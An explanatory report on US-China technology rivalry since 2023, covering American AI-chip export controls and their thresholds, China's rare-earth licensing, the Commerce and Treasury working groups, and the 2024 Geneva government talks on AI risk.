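# US-China Technology Rivalry and Dialogue on AI and Trade since 2023

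## Export controls, official channels and what separation means

The United States and China lead the world in developing artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2022 each has increasingly restricted what the other can buy from it. Washington limits sales of advanced computer chips and the machines that make them, while Beijing limits sales of minerals that foreign factories need. Meanwhile, officials of the two governments have kept meeting to discuss tariffs, these restrictions and, at times, the dangers of AI. The main instrument of the rivalry is the export control, a rule that forbids or requires a licence for sending a good, software or know-how to certain countries, companies or uses. The two governments' ability to discuss shared AI risks while using such rules on each other depends a good deal on how the rules work and which officials meet.

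### How an American export control works

Suppose an American firm wants to ship a hundred A100 processors to a cloud company in Shanghai. The A100, made by the Californian company Nvidia, was for several years the standard chip for training AI models. The exporter first checks the chip against a list of goods that have both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, keeps this list. Each entry has a code and a technical description, and the entry for AI chips is 3A090. If the chip fits the description, the exporter then checks the destination, because an entry may apply to some countries and not to others.

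Next comes the buyer. BIS also keeps the Entity List, a list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence, usually refused. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes its members as organisations involved, or potentially involved, in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy. A listed company may need a licence even for goods that its neighbour can buy freely. The list works by name, which is its weakness. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, was on it when it sold its Honor business to a Chinese government consortium in November 2020. BIS never listed Honor, and Honor went back to dealing with American suppliers. (A 2025 rule extending the list to affiliates of listed firms did not last long: BIS suspended it from 10 November 2025, according to the Federal Register (2025).)

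Goods that require a licence can still be exported if the application is approved. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and other agencies judge each application under a published policy, which can be a presumption of approval, a case-by-case review or a presumption of denial. In 2022 the policy for AI chips going to China was, with few exceptions, denial. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review. The exporter has to certify, among other things, that the sale will not make American customers wait longer and that its shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of its shipments to US customers. More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial. A government can therefore loosen or tighten a control a great deal without changing the list of controlled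 goods, which is partly why controls are so easy to bargain over.

American rules also apply to goods made and sold entirely outside the United States. The October 2022 chip controls cover foreign items that are the "direct product" of American technology, software or plant, as the law firm DLA Piper explained in *Semiconductors and supercomputers* (2022). Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule. BIS had already used a version of it against Huawei in 2020, requiring chipmakers anywhere to follow US rules if they made chips for Huawei with American tools. In October 2023 it did the same to two Chinese designers of AI chips, Biren and Moore Threads, and their subsidiaries. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) needs a BIS licence to send these firms their own chips, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg in *More Products and Countries Added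 to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. This applies even if the foundry is in Taiwan and the design and customer are both Chinese. The rule has force because almost every advanced chip factory uses American equipment or design software.

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in China, even if the receiving office is in another country. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes this requirement as still fully in force. BIS expanded the licence requirements again in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), they now also cover exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, and chips bound for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

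### The chip rules of October 2022 and October 2023

In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the US government explained why it was restricting exports to all of China instead of only to listed military buyers. It argued that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its own citizens. Beijing's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, made it hard to tell civilian customers from military ones. The rule therefore covered chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment bound for China. It also required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips, wherever the equipment came from.

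BIS's chip controls applied only to chips that met two conditions. A chip had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more, and its computing speed, weighted by the size of the numbers it handles, had to be at least 4,800. The link speed mattered because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another.

The A100 met both conditions. Nvidia responded with a version for China, the A800, which had the same processor but a link slowed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, making it legal to sell. A year later, as the National Law Review (2023) reported, BIS replaced the link-speed test with two measures that Nvidia could not get round as easily.

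One of them is total processing performance (TPP), the measure of a chip's computing power that US rules still use. The full definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, added up over all the processing units on the chip.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and AI models consist almost entirely of such steps. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers count each step as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip handles several sizes, the highest result counts.

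Nvidia's data sheet gives the A100 a peak of 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Half of that is 156 trillion multiply-and-add steps, so:

TPP = 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992.

With 8-bit numbers the chip is twice as fast and the numbers are half as long, so the answer is the same. The threshold is 4,800, and the A100 is over it by 4%. (Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high for data with many zeros in it, which BIS tells exporters to ignore.)

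The other new measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies it as a way to stop buyers from getting around the controls with a larger number of smaller chips that together equal a forbidden one. The A100, for example, has an area of 826 square millimetres and a density of about 6.0. If it were cut in half, each piece would have a TPP of 2,496, far below 4,800, but the density would still be about 6.0. The 2023 rule controls any data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92, so each half would also need a licence.

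BIS added a second tier below this top one for weaker data-centre chips. It covered chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could send these to China if they notified BIS and it did not object within 25 days. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell below both tiers.

| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
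|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Controlled | Controlled |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Not controlled | Controlled |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Not controlled | Not controlled |

Nvidia's H20 chip fell 32 points below the 2,400 threshold. This was hardly accidental, since engineers normally design to a numerical limit once the regulator publishes it. In 2025, BIS told Nvidia to apply for a licence for the H20 even though it was below the threshold.

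The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement beyond China to several dozen other countries, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) believed that Chinese buyers were getting chips through third countries and using data centres abroad. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), extended controls to more types of chipmaking machine. A ban on selling chips does little in the long run if the buyer can import the machines to make its own.

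Some people in the United States objected to the controls. In one of the 43 comments that BIS answered in 2023, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. Other commenters complained that BIS had consulted industry too little and given no time to prepare. BIS replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers six months to stockpile. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes diplomacy harder. Controls work best as a surprise, so American officials have good reason not to mention upcoming ones in talks with their Chinese counterparts.

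### China's minerals, and why each side can hurt the other

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) runs a similar licensing system. A Chinese company that wants to export a controlled mineral applies to MOFCOM, stating who will use it and for what, and MOFCOM approves, refuses or delays the application. The best-known controlled minerals are the rare earths, a group of metals refined mostly in China and used in magnets, cars, weapons and chipmaking equipment. China has also restricted exports of gallium and germanium, which are used in specialised chips and optics, and of antimony and graphite.

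In April 2025 China began to require licences to export several rare earths. The shortages that followed threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, 2026). China then copied the global reach of American export controls by announcing worldwide controls on rare earths in October 2025, but later agreed to suspend them in exchange for the United States suspending its affiliates rule, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025).

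Beijing regularly complains that Washington stretches the idea of national security to hold back China's development, and it presents its own mineral licensing as ordinary practice for goods with military uses. The Congressional Research Service treats the mineral controls, along with Chinese antitrust cases against American chip companies, as pressure and retaliation. Both accounts of the mineral controls can be true, because rare earths are used in missiles and China introduced the April 2025 licensing requirements during a tariff fight.

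Each side has power over the other because neither can quickly replace what it buys. China has nothing that fully matches the best American-designed chips or the machines used to make them. The United States and its allies have deposits of rare earths but little capacity to refine them, and a refinery takes years to build. Chip controls take effect more slowly than mineral controls. A Chinese AI company that can't get new chips still has its old ones, plus any it has stockpiled or can rent, so it falls behind over months and years, while a car factory without rare earth magnets stops in weeks. China's mineral licensing is therefore probably the stronger weapon in a short confrontation, even if the chip controls matter more in the long run.

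Both countries' export controls also become less effective with use. American controls encourage Chinese customers to buy Chinese chips, and Chinese controls give everyone else a reason to pay for refineries. Some Americans conclude that Washington should allow more chip sales to keep China dependent. Others answer that Beijing was pursuing self-reliance anyway and that sales would only fill the gaps in its own production.

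### Who speaks for each government

An official channel is a standing arrangement through which the two governments talk, and the department that leads it strongly influences what it can discuss. On the American side, the White House settles disputes between departments, and only the president can trade a concession in one field for a gain in another. The Treasury handles finance and has often led the economic talks. It writes the rules that restrict American investment in Chinese chips and AI, but Commerce is responsible for export controls. Commerce promotes American exports and, through BIS, also forbids some of them. The State Department conducts general diplomacy, including arms control.

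Vice Premier He Lifeng, who took charge of economic affairs in March 2023, is Beijing's central figure on trade and ranks above the ministers. MOFCOM takes part in the trade talks and issues the mineral licences. The foreign ministry handles security questions, prepares summits and presents them to the public.

Ganglani's account of a few days in November 2026 shows the usual division of labour. The US Commerce Department published and defended a new chip rule, and MOFCOM expressed "strong dissatisfaction". Meanwhile, the Chinese foreign ministry was promoting the leaders' upcoming meeting. Two months earlier, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had announced that the trade truce would run until 10 January 2027.

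The two line-ups do not match. If the Treasury leads for the United States and the vice premier leads for China, the Chinese side can offer rare earth licences on the spot, while the American side must go back to Commerce or the White House before it can offer chips. If diplomats lead on both sides, neither delegation controls any licences. That makes it easier to stay on a subject such as AI accidents, but it also means that nobody in the room can act on a grievance about chips.

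Scholars, scientists and former officials also hold unofficial talks, which diplomats call Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials attend. Because the participants cannot commit their governments to anything, they can suggest ideas that no official could openly propose, and they can keep meeting when official talks stop. After an official meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout, and a topic that appears in only one readout is often the one they disagreed about. Unofficial meetings may produce a joint statement or nothing public at all.

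### Linkage, and three tests of separation

Linkage means making progress on one issue depend on concessions or conduct on another. China long sought to link export controls to other issues, and the United States refused. The Congressional Research Service records that American practice was to reject Chinese attempts to negotiate over controls, and that some former officials objected when Washington began to do so in 2025. They worried that controls that protect national security should not be traded for concessions, and that trading them makes the security argument look weak. The case for linkage is that a government that badly wants something should use whatever the other side badly wants as leverage.

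Separation, the opposite policy, means keeping talks about AI risk apart from trade and export controls, with separate agendas and institutions, so that a dispute over one does not stop the other. Each of these conditions can be used to test whether the two are separate. For example, two countries that share a river might hold talks about flood warnings while they argue about steel.

- **Is the agenda separate?** The upstream country fails this test if it offers its water-level readings only in return for a lower tariff on its steel.
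- **Are the officials and institutions separate?** The talks pass if engineers from the two water ministries run the flood meetings and have no say over steel.
- **Do the talks survive a dispute over the other subject?** The downstream country doubles its steel tariff on Monday, and on Thursday the engineers hold their flood meeting as planned.

A channel can pass one test and fail another. Engineers may have a fully separate agenda and still miss a meeting because their president told them to stay home. Or one minister may run both sets of talks and keep them going through every dispute because that minister needs both. Survival is the hardest of the three tests to judge, because a channel that has never met during a serious dispute has not shown whether it can survive one. When a meeting is cancelled, the timing alone does not prove the cause, because governments can have several reasons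 for cancelling and announce only the one that suits them.

Separation is also harder for AI than for the river, because flood gauges have nothing to do with steel, while AI talks and export controls concern the same technology. BIS justified the 2023 chip rule by the danger of what China might do with the most advanced AI models. Chinese officials who come to discuss the dangers of advanced AI therefore meet a government that already counts China's possession of it among those dangers. If American officials ask how Chinese laboratories train and test their strongest models, BIS could use the answers to write the next control.

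## The Commerce and Treasury working groups of 2023 and 2024

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims as its territory. In protest, Beijing broke off official talks on military contacts, climate change, drug trafficking and several other subjects. President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed to rebuild contacts when they met in Bali that November. In February 2023 a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States, and an American fighter jet shot it down. Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing. He went in June, and Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen followed in July.

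Regular trade talks had lapsed earlier and for other reasons. The main forum, the Joint Commission on Commerce and Trade, dated from 1983 and had not met since 2016. In Beijing in August 2023, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo agreed to a working group, which Bogusz (2023) described in *Dialogue to maintain dialogue* as the commission's replacement.

### What the two commerce ministries set up

Raimondo met the Chinese commerce minister, Wang Wentao, for about four hours on 28 August, as Swanson and Bradsher reported in The New York Times. Raimondo and Wang created two bodies. The commercial issues working group brought together officials and company representatives to seek solutions to trade and investment problems. It was to meet twice a year at vice-minister level, starting in the United States in early 2024. The export control enforcement information exchange was for officials only, one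 rank lower, and first met the next day at MOFCOM in Beijing. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce* does not specify how often it would meet. Raimondo expected "several" more meetings in person and constant informal contact.

The ministers also promised to meet at least once a year. Their experts would discuss how to protect the trade secrets that companies hand over when applying for official licences.

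The two governments described the exchange differently. Washington's name for it included "enforcement", meaning how BIS checks that exporters and buyers obey the rules and how it responds to violations. MOFCOM (2023) omitted the word, calling it an "export control information exchange" in which each government would explain its system, learn about the other's policies and pass on its companies' complaints. On the Chinese reading, the chip controls themselves were a legitimate topic for discussion.

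The US choice of delegate fit the narrower version. Matthew Axelrod, who led the exchange for the United States, was the assistant secretary in charge of BIS's agents and inspectors, while a different assistant secretary oversaw the writing of the rules. Axelrod could explain inspections to Chinese officials but had no authority to offer them a higher chip threshold.

### Explaining controls without negotiating them

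Raimondo said in Beijing, "We are not compromising or negotiating on matters of national security. Period," according to Malay Mail (2023). US officials followed this rule in all the Commerce talks and repeated some version of it after nearly every meeting. They would explain what the controls covered and why, and listen to complaints, but would not offer to change a control in return for anything. Chinese officials immediately asked Raimondo to lift restrictions on some advanced technologies and to withdraw a new executive order limiting American investment in Chinese technology companies. She refused both requests, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Officials Talk Export Enforcement, End-Use Checks With China* (2023).

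The remaining discussions were mostly about end-use checks, in which a BIS officer visits a foreign buyer to see whether a controlled product is where the exporter said it would be and is being used as stated. In China these checks require the government's cooperation, and Beijing allowed none for more than two years before October 2022.

BIS then gave governments 60 days from a request to make a check possible. If a government missed that deadline, BIS could put the company on its Unverified List, which warns exporters that BIS has been unable to confirm who a buyer is or how it uses American goods. After another 60 days, BIS could move the company to the Entity List. The *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* (2023), prepared for a House hearing that December, reported a record of more than 130 completed checks in China in the 2023 fiscal year and said the new policy "led directly" to them.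 BIS also took 27 Chinese organisations off the Unverified List in August 2023, shortly before Raimondo's trip.

These are the best results anyone can point to in this field, but they owe little to the exchange, which first met with only a month left in the fiscal year. A year later Axelrod was still praising Chinese cooperation, and The Star's *Senior US official praises China's cooperation on export controls for technology transfers* (2024) dates the improvement to the end of China's coronavirus lockdowns, about two months after the listing threat. The threat and the reopening got the checks started, though it's hard to say how much each contributed, and the exchange may have helped the checks continue.

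Beijing never accepted the American premise that security controls were separate from trade. At the August meeting, Wang complained that Washington was stretching the idea of national security and said that it should "match its words with actions", according to Xinhua's *Chinese commerce minister holds talks with U.S. counterpart* (2023). China still took part in the exchange, and after the working group's meeting in April 2024, MOFCOM reported an agreement to "give full play" to the group, according to Export Compliance Daily's *First US-China Commercial Working Group Talks Tariffs, Export Controls* (2024). In its own account of the meeting, Washington repeated that it "will not negotiate" on national security.

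By September 2024 the Chinese side had a more pointed request. It wanted the United States to clarify the "boundaries" of national security in trade, a phrase that appears in Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold professional, rational, pragmatic talks on policy, business issues* (2024) and that Wang repeated to Raimondo in a call the next month. The request was clever because China appeared to be asking only for an explanation. American officials liked to say that they were building a "small yard" with a "high fence", so they could reasonably be asked where the fence ran. But a published boundary works as a promise about future controls, and after Nvidia's A800, BIS did not want to limit what it could restrict next.

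### The Treasury groups

On 22 September 2023, Yellen and Vice Premier He Lifeng started two more working groups, following up their talks in Beijing in July. The US Treasury led both for Washington, working with China's Ministry of Finance in the economic group and the People's Bank of China, the central bank, in the financial group. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Department Announces Launch of Economic and Financial Working Groups* (2023), both groups would meet at the vice minister level on "a regular cadence" and report to Yellen and He. This gave the Treasury groups a more direct route than the Commerce groups had to someone in Beijing who could settle issues.

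The groups mostly discussed topics such as growth, industrial overcapacity and financial regulation. The economic group met more often than its Commerce counterpart. Its fifth meeting, in Beijing in September 2024, lasted two days and included officials from other agencies, according to the U.S. Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2024). The financial group's clearest result came in August 2024, when the Treasury and China's central bank exchanged letters on financial stability and agreed on whom each would contact in a crisis.

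| Body | Leading departments | Planned frequency | Known meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial issues working group | US Commerce and MOFCOM | Twice a year | Washington, April 2024; Tianjin, September 2024 |
| Export control enforcement information exchange | BIS and MOFCOM | None announced | First in Beijing, August 2023 |
| Economic working group | US Treasury and Ministry of Finance | Regular | Seven, October 2023 to December 2024 |
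| Financial working group | US Treasury and People's Bank of China | Regular | At least five, October 2023 to August 2024 |

### The October 2023 chip rule

On 17 October 2023, seven weeks after the exchange first met and less than four weeks after the Treasury groups began, BIS published the rule that closed the A800 loophole and added more Chinese firms to the Entity List. Reuters had reported at the start of the month that Washington had told Beijing to expect an update. *China protests Biden's 'improper' new chip controls* (2023), an Associated Press story in Fortune, cited a senior official who said that the US government had not discussed the rule's parameters with China. In its first real test, the American policy therefore worked as Raimondo had described it, giving Chinese officials notice of the update but no say in its contents.

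According to China Daily's *Beijing opposes US curbs on semiconductors to China* (2023), MOFCOM accused Washington of "unilateral bullying" and of abusing export controls, and promised "necessary measures". Three days after the rule, China announced that exporters would need licences for some kinds of graphite, a material used in batteries. Beijing said the graphite rule was not aimed at any particular country.

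There is no sign that either government cancelled a meeting of any of the four bodies because of the chip rule. The economic working group held its first session, a two-hour video meeting, about a week after the rule, and the U.S. Treasury Department called it "productive and substantive". Raimondo and Wang met in person in mid-November, the day after Biden and Xi's summit at Woodside, California. They planned the first meeting of their ministries' working group and set a date in January for the experts on trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Meeting with Minister of Commerce of China*. Wang objected to the chip rule but continued with the rest of the agenda.

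On 2 December 2024 BIS restricted exports of the high-speed memory used in AI chips and added 140 organisations to the Entity List. The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The economic working group still met as planned on 12 December in Johannesburg, alongside a G20 meeting. Jay Shambaugh of the Treasury and Vice Finance Minister Liao Min led the session (U.S. Treasury Department's *READOUT* (2024)).

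Beijing walked out of talks in 2022 because of Taiwan but kept talking after two rounds of chip controls. In 2023 this was probably partly because Xi was due to visit California in November, and breaking off the dialogue in October would have spoiled the preparations. Taiwan also involves a sovereignty claim on which Chinese leaders leave themselves no room to compromise, while chip controls were by then a familiar grievance. The talks also required very little of Beijing, which made the channels durable but limited what they could achieve. China had made no concession that it could withdraw in protest, and by leaving it would have lost a regular chance to complain to the officials responsible.

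### What companies got out of it

Two American chipmakers, Micron and Intel, were the obvious test cases. In May 2023 China barred operators of important infrastructure from buying products from Micron, a maker of memory chips. That summer Chinese regulators withheld approval of a large acquisition by Intel until the deal collapsed. Raimondo raised both cases in Beijing but resolved neither, saying it would have been unrealistic to expect a solution on a first visit. Micron still had problems in China after the working group ended. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the company planned to stop supplying server chips to data centres there.

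Companies had a smaller part in the working group than the August announcement suggested. Before the first meeting, in Washington in April 2024, the US-China Business Council (USCBC), which represents American firms, gave both governments a list of problems its members wanted them to address. It also co-hosted a reception for the heads of the two delegations, Under Secretary of Commerce Marisa Lago and Vice Minister Wang Shouwen (USCBC's *US and Chinese Delegations Meet in Washington*). The meeting produced modest results. Xinhua's *China-U.S. commercial, trade working group holds first vice-ministerial meeting* (2024) lists support for trade promotion events and for cooperation on clean energy and women's health. The Americans added technical exchanges between the agencies that investigate unfairly priced imports.

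The second meeting, in Tianjin that September, covered more of foreign companies' complaints, including China's restrictions on sending data abroad. The group was meant to find solutions, but according to USCBC's *Second Commercial Issues Working Group Sees Incremental Progress on Cross-Cutting Issues*, both sides were open to more discussion of data transfers and some government purchasing policies, while overcapacity and opaque regulation remained problems.

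Raimondo and Wang spoke by telephone on 8 October 2024, and their accounts of the call hardly overlap. In MOFCOM's *Commerce Minister Wang Wentao held a phone call*, Wang credits the two ministries with progress in "addressing specific concerns of enterprises" and objects to American policy on chips and on internet-connected Chinese cars. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Readout of Secretary Raimondo's Call with Minister of Commerce of China*, Raimondo says American businesses were still worried that regulation was becoming less transparent. The published accounts do not identify a company whose problem the working group solved. Governments rarely publicise such favours, though, so some small licensing or customs problem may well have gone away after an official raised it.

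### The critics in Congress

Ten days before the Beijing meeting, Senator Bill Hagerty and Representatives Mike Gallagher, Michael McCaul and Young Kim, all senior Republicans, wrote to Raimondo to object to any working group on export controls (Office of Senator Hagerty, 2023). They called it "deeply inappropriate" for the official in charge of export controls to let China influence those controls "in any manner". They wrote that Beijing had for years offered working groups as if they were concessions, and that American officials had repeatedly been fooled. They also predicted that China would never give American inspectors meaningful access to its factories. When Raimondo went ahead, McCaul called the decision "at best naive, but also dangerous" (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *McCaul on Admin Decision to Start Working Group with China*, 2023) and pointed out that China had hacked her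 email.

The Commerce Department replied that the exchange was a way to explain enforcement and gave China no say in it. Raimondo argued that more communication would reduce miscalculation and "unnecessary tension". Some former Commerce officials, unconvinced by either side, told the trade publication Inside U.S. Trade that the exchange would probably do the United States little good, though they disagreed about whether it was worth starting (Inside U.S. Trade's *Former officials*).

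The record goes against the critics' main charge. BIS tightened the chip controls seven weeks after the exchange opened and did not consult China on the details. By December 2023 the Biden administration had put more than 300 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, according to a Bloomberg report in the freight journal AJOT. The prediction about inspectors is harder to judge. Inspectors made more than 130 checks, but that count does not show how much they were able to see. In December 2023 McCaul issued a report urging Washington to renegotiate the terms on which China allows the checks, which would have required talking to China about export controls.

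Another complaint in the Republicans' letter was better founded. They cited a news report that the State Department was considering taking a Chinese organisation off the Entity List, despite its alleged part in human rights abuses, in exchange for a working group on fentanyl. On 16 November 2023, the day after the Woodside summit, the Commerce Department removed a police forensic science institute from the list (Export Compliance Daily, 2023). It had listed the institute in 2020 over abuses in Xinjiang. The State Department defended the removal by citing China's steps against the fentanyl trade. The administration had thus linked the Entity List to another issue while Raimondo's officials were refusing to bargain over it. Their rule against negotiating applied within the Commerce channels but did not prevent the White House from making a trade elsewhere.

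### After January 2025

Raimondo, Yellen, Axelrod, Lago and Shambaugh were all political appointees who left office with Biden in January 2025. None of the four bodies rested on a treaty or a law, so they depended on the support of the next administration, which preferred to bargain directly at a higher level. Neither government appears to have announced the end of any of the groups, but they stopped meeting in their old form. The economic and financial groups' subjects passed to the trade negotiations between He Lifeng and the new Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. By late 2025, after talks in Kuala Lumpur, both sides were speaking of a trade "consultation mechanism", according to a report from the state-owned Global Times that Fudan University republished. In January 2026, American companies were asking for regular talks between the governments to resume, as Porylo reported in *AmCham Calls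 For Greater U.S., China Engagement*.

The rule against negotiating also ended after the change of government. In July 2025, Democrats on the House committee on China wrote to the Commerce Department that the country could not allow "the lines between national security policy and trade policy to become blurred" (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2025)). Two years earlier, the committee's Republican chairman had signed the letter that made much the same point to Raimondo.

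## The Geneva AI talks and the nuclear weapons statement of 2024

At the Woodside summit on 15 November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, the first official attempt to discuss AI risk on its own. The White House said the talks were meant to address "the risks of advanced AI systems" and improve AI safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called the agreement a modest result and found the Chinese statement vaguer than the White House's. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) is two sentences long and gives no date or topics for the talks.

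Before the summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American foundation, said that the White House was interested in limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control, the chain of people and equipment through which a leader orders a nuclear strike. The presidents did not make a joint statement, though a newspaper report that weekend had raised hopes of one, according to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023).

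Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said he believed Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, were sincere about the talks but in much less of a hurry than the Americans (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). Five months passed before Blinken and Wang, meeting in Beijing in April 2024, agreed to hold the first session.

American officials told reporters before the session that it would cover risk and safety, mainly in advanced systems, and that they planned to exchange views without seeking a particular result, according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). In *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, Martina and Hunnicutt quoted a senior official who ruled out joint research and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation". Raimondo had set the same rule for the Commerce talks.

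### Geneva, 14 May 2024

Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security on the White House National Security Council, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. Their team came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024). Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. He brought officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

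The US Commerce Department, which writes the chip controls, attended the talks, but China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM), which usually objected to the controls, did not. The Commerce Department also housed a new institute for testing AI models, which may be why it took part. Neither government listed anyone from its armed forces.

Each delegation explained how its government approached AI risk. The Americans said that AI had to be safe, secure and trustworthy for countries to benefit from it. The Chinese said that it should serve people and that the United Nations should lead in governing it. Each side also made a complaint that appears only in its own readout. *China's readout of the first Sino-U.S. intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, contains an English version of the Chinese text.

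| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI | Washington "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | Not mentioned |
| American technology restrictions | Not mentioned | Beijing took a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure" |
| International rules | Build "global consensus" on safe AI | A global framework and standards, with the UN in the lead |
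| What comes next | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what the two presidents agreed in California |

The White House did not explain what it meant by misuse. The official who briefed Reuters had said China's use of AI in its civilian, military and security sectors often undermined the security of the United States and its allies. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests the complaint was also about surveillance, disinformation and human rights.

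BIS had justified the chip controls by what China might do with advanced AI, so American officials who objected to Chinese misuse of AI in Geneva were also making the case for the controls. Chinese officials who replied by attacking the controls were still largely on the same subject. The Americans had left export controls off their agenda to keep the two issues separate, but the agenda still included the concern about misuse that the controls were meant to address.

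Four people who attended the talks described a disappointing day to the Los Angeles Times. They said the American team arrived with high hopes, but the Chinese dismissed its worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to export controls. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, concedes that the session produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work. He doesn't name those areas, and neither government published a list.

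Accounts of the meeting's subject also differ somewhat. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) describes it as focused on military uses of AI. That is hard to reconcile with the two delegations, which listed no military officials, and the two readouts, which contain nothing specific about weapons. *Biden, Xi agree that humans, not AI, should control nuclear arms* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt) reported that the Geneva talks were not believed to have touched on nuclear decisions.

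Biden announced a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars on the same day as the Geneva talks. The delegations met anyway, and neither government mentioned tariffs in its readout.

### Why no second session followed

Both governments said they wanted to continue the AI talks. Sullivan went to Beijing in late August 2024 for two days of talks with Wang Yi. According to the Chinese readout, which Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi* printed beside the American one, they agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time" and to arrange a video call between the two militaries' theatre commanders, the officers in charge of regional forces. By mid-November the White House was welcoming contacts between those commanders, so the two governments could evidently arrange a meeting within weeks when both wanted one, but the AI delegations had not met again.

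Sullivan thinks this was because Beijing did not much care about the subject. American officials wanted to discuss extreme risks, such as a system that escapes human control. These worries mostly concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Chinese policy focused on using AI in factories and services, and Sullivan thinks this made the American worries seem abstract to Chinese officials.

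Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in Geneva, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in AGI or as ignorant of its risks as they claimed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that the heads of China's top laboratories complain that they have too little computing power to keep up. This is good evidence about Chinese engineers in 2026, but weaker evidence about the diplomats and planners who went to Geneva in 2024. They could have understood the risk and still ranked it below chips.

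The chip controls may have put Beijing off the AI talks. The Chinese readout was sharp only on that subject, and the Americans had ruled out any movement on it. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, argued a week after the session that talks on AI could not be fully separated from the rest of the relationship, and highlighted the Chinese complaint about restrictions. Sullivan adds that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. But Chinese officials kept coming to the Commerce and Treasury meetings, where the Americans were just as unwilling to bargain over chips. The refusal to negotiate could be the whole explanation only if Beijing got something from the economic meetings that it did not get from an AI meeting. It probably did, since those meetings also dealt with tariffs, investment and financial stability.

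MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the conversation drifted into politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs partly agrees, noting that the foreign ministry's America department led the Chinese side instead of the agencies that usually negotiate on AI governance. Beijing seems to have treated the dialogue as another way to steady relations, like earlier talks on climate. But the Chinese delegation also included officials from the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator, and the two Americans in charge held national security and diplomatic posts. A mismatch between the delegations may explain why the session wandered, but not why neither government fixed the problem by sending different people to a second one.

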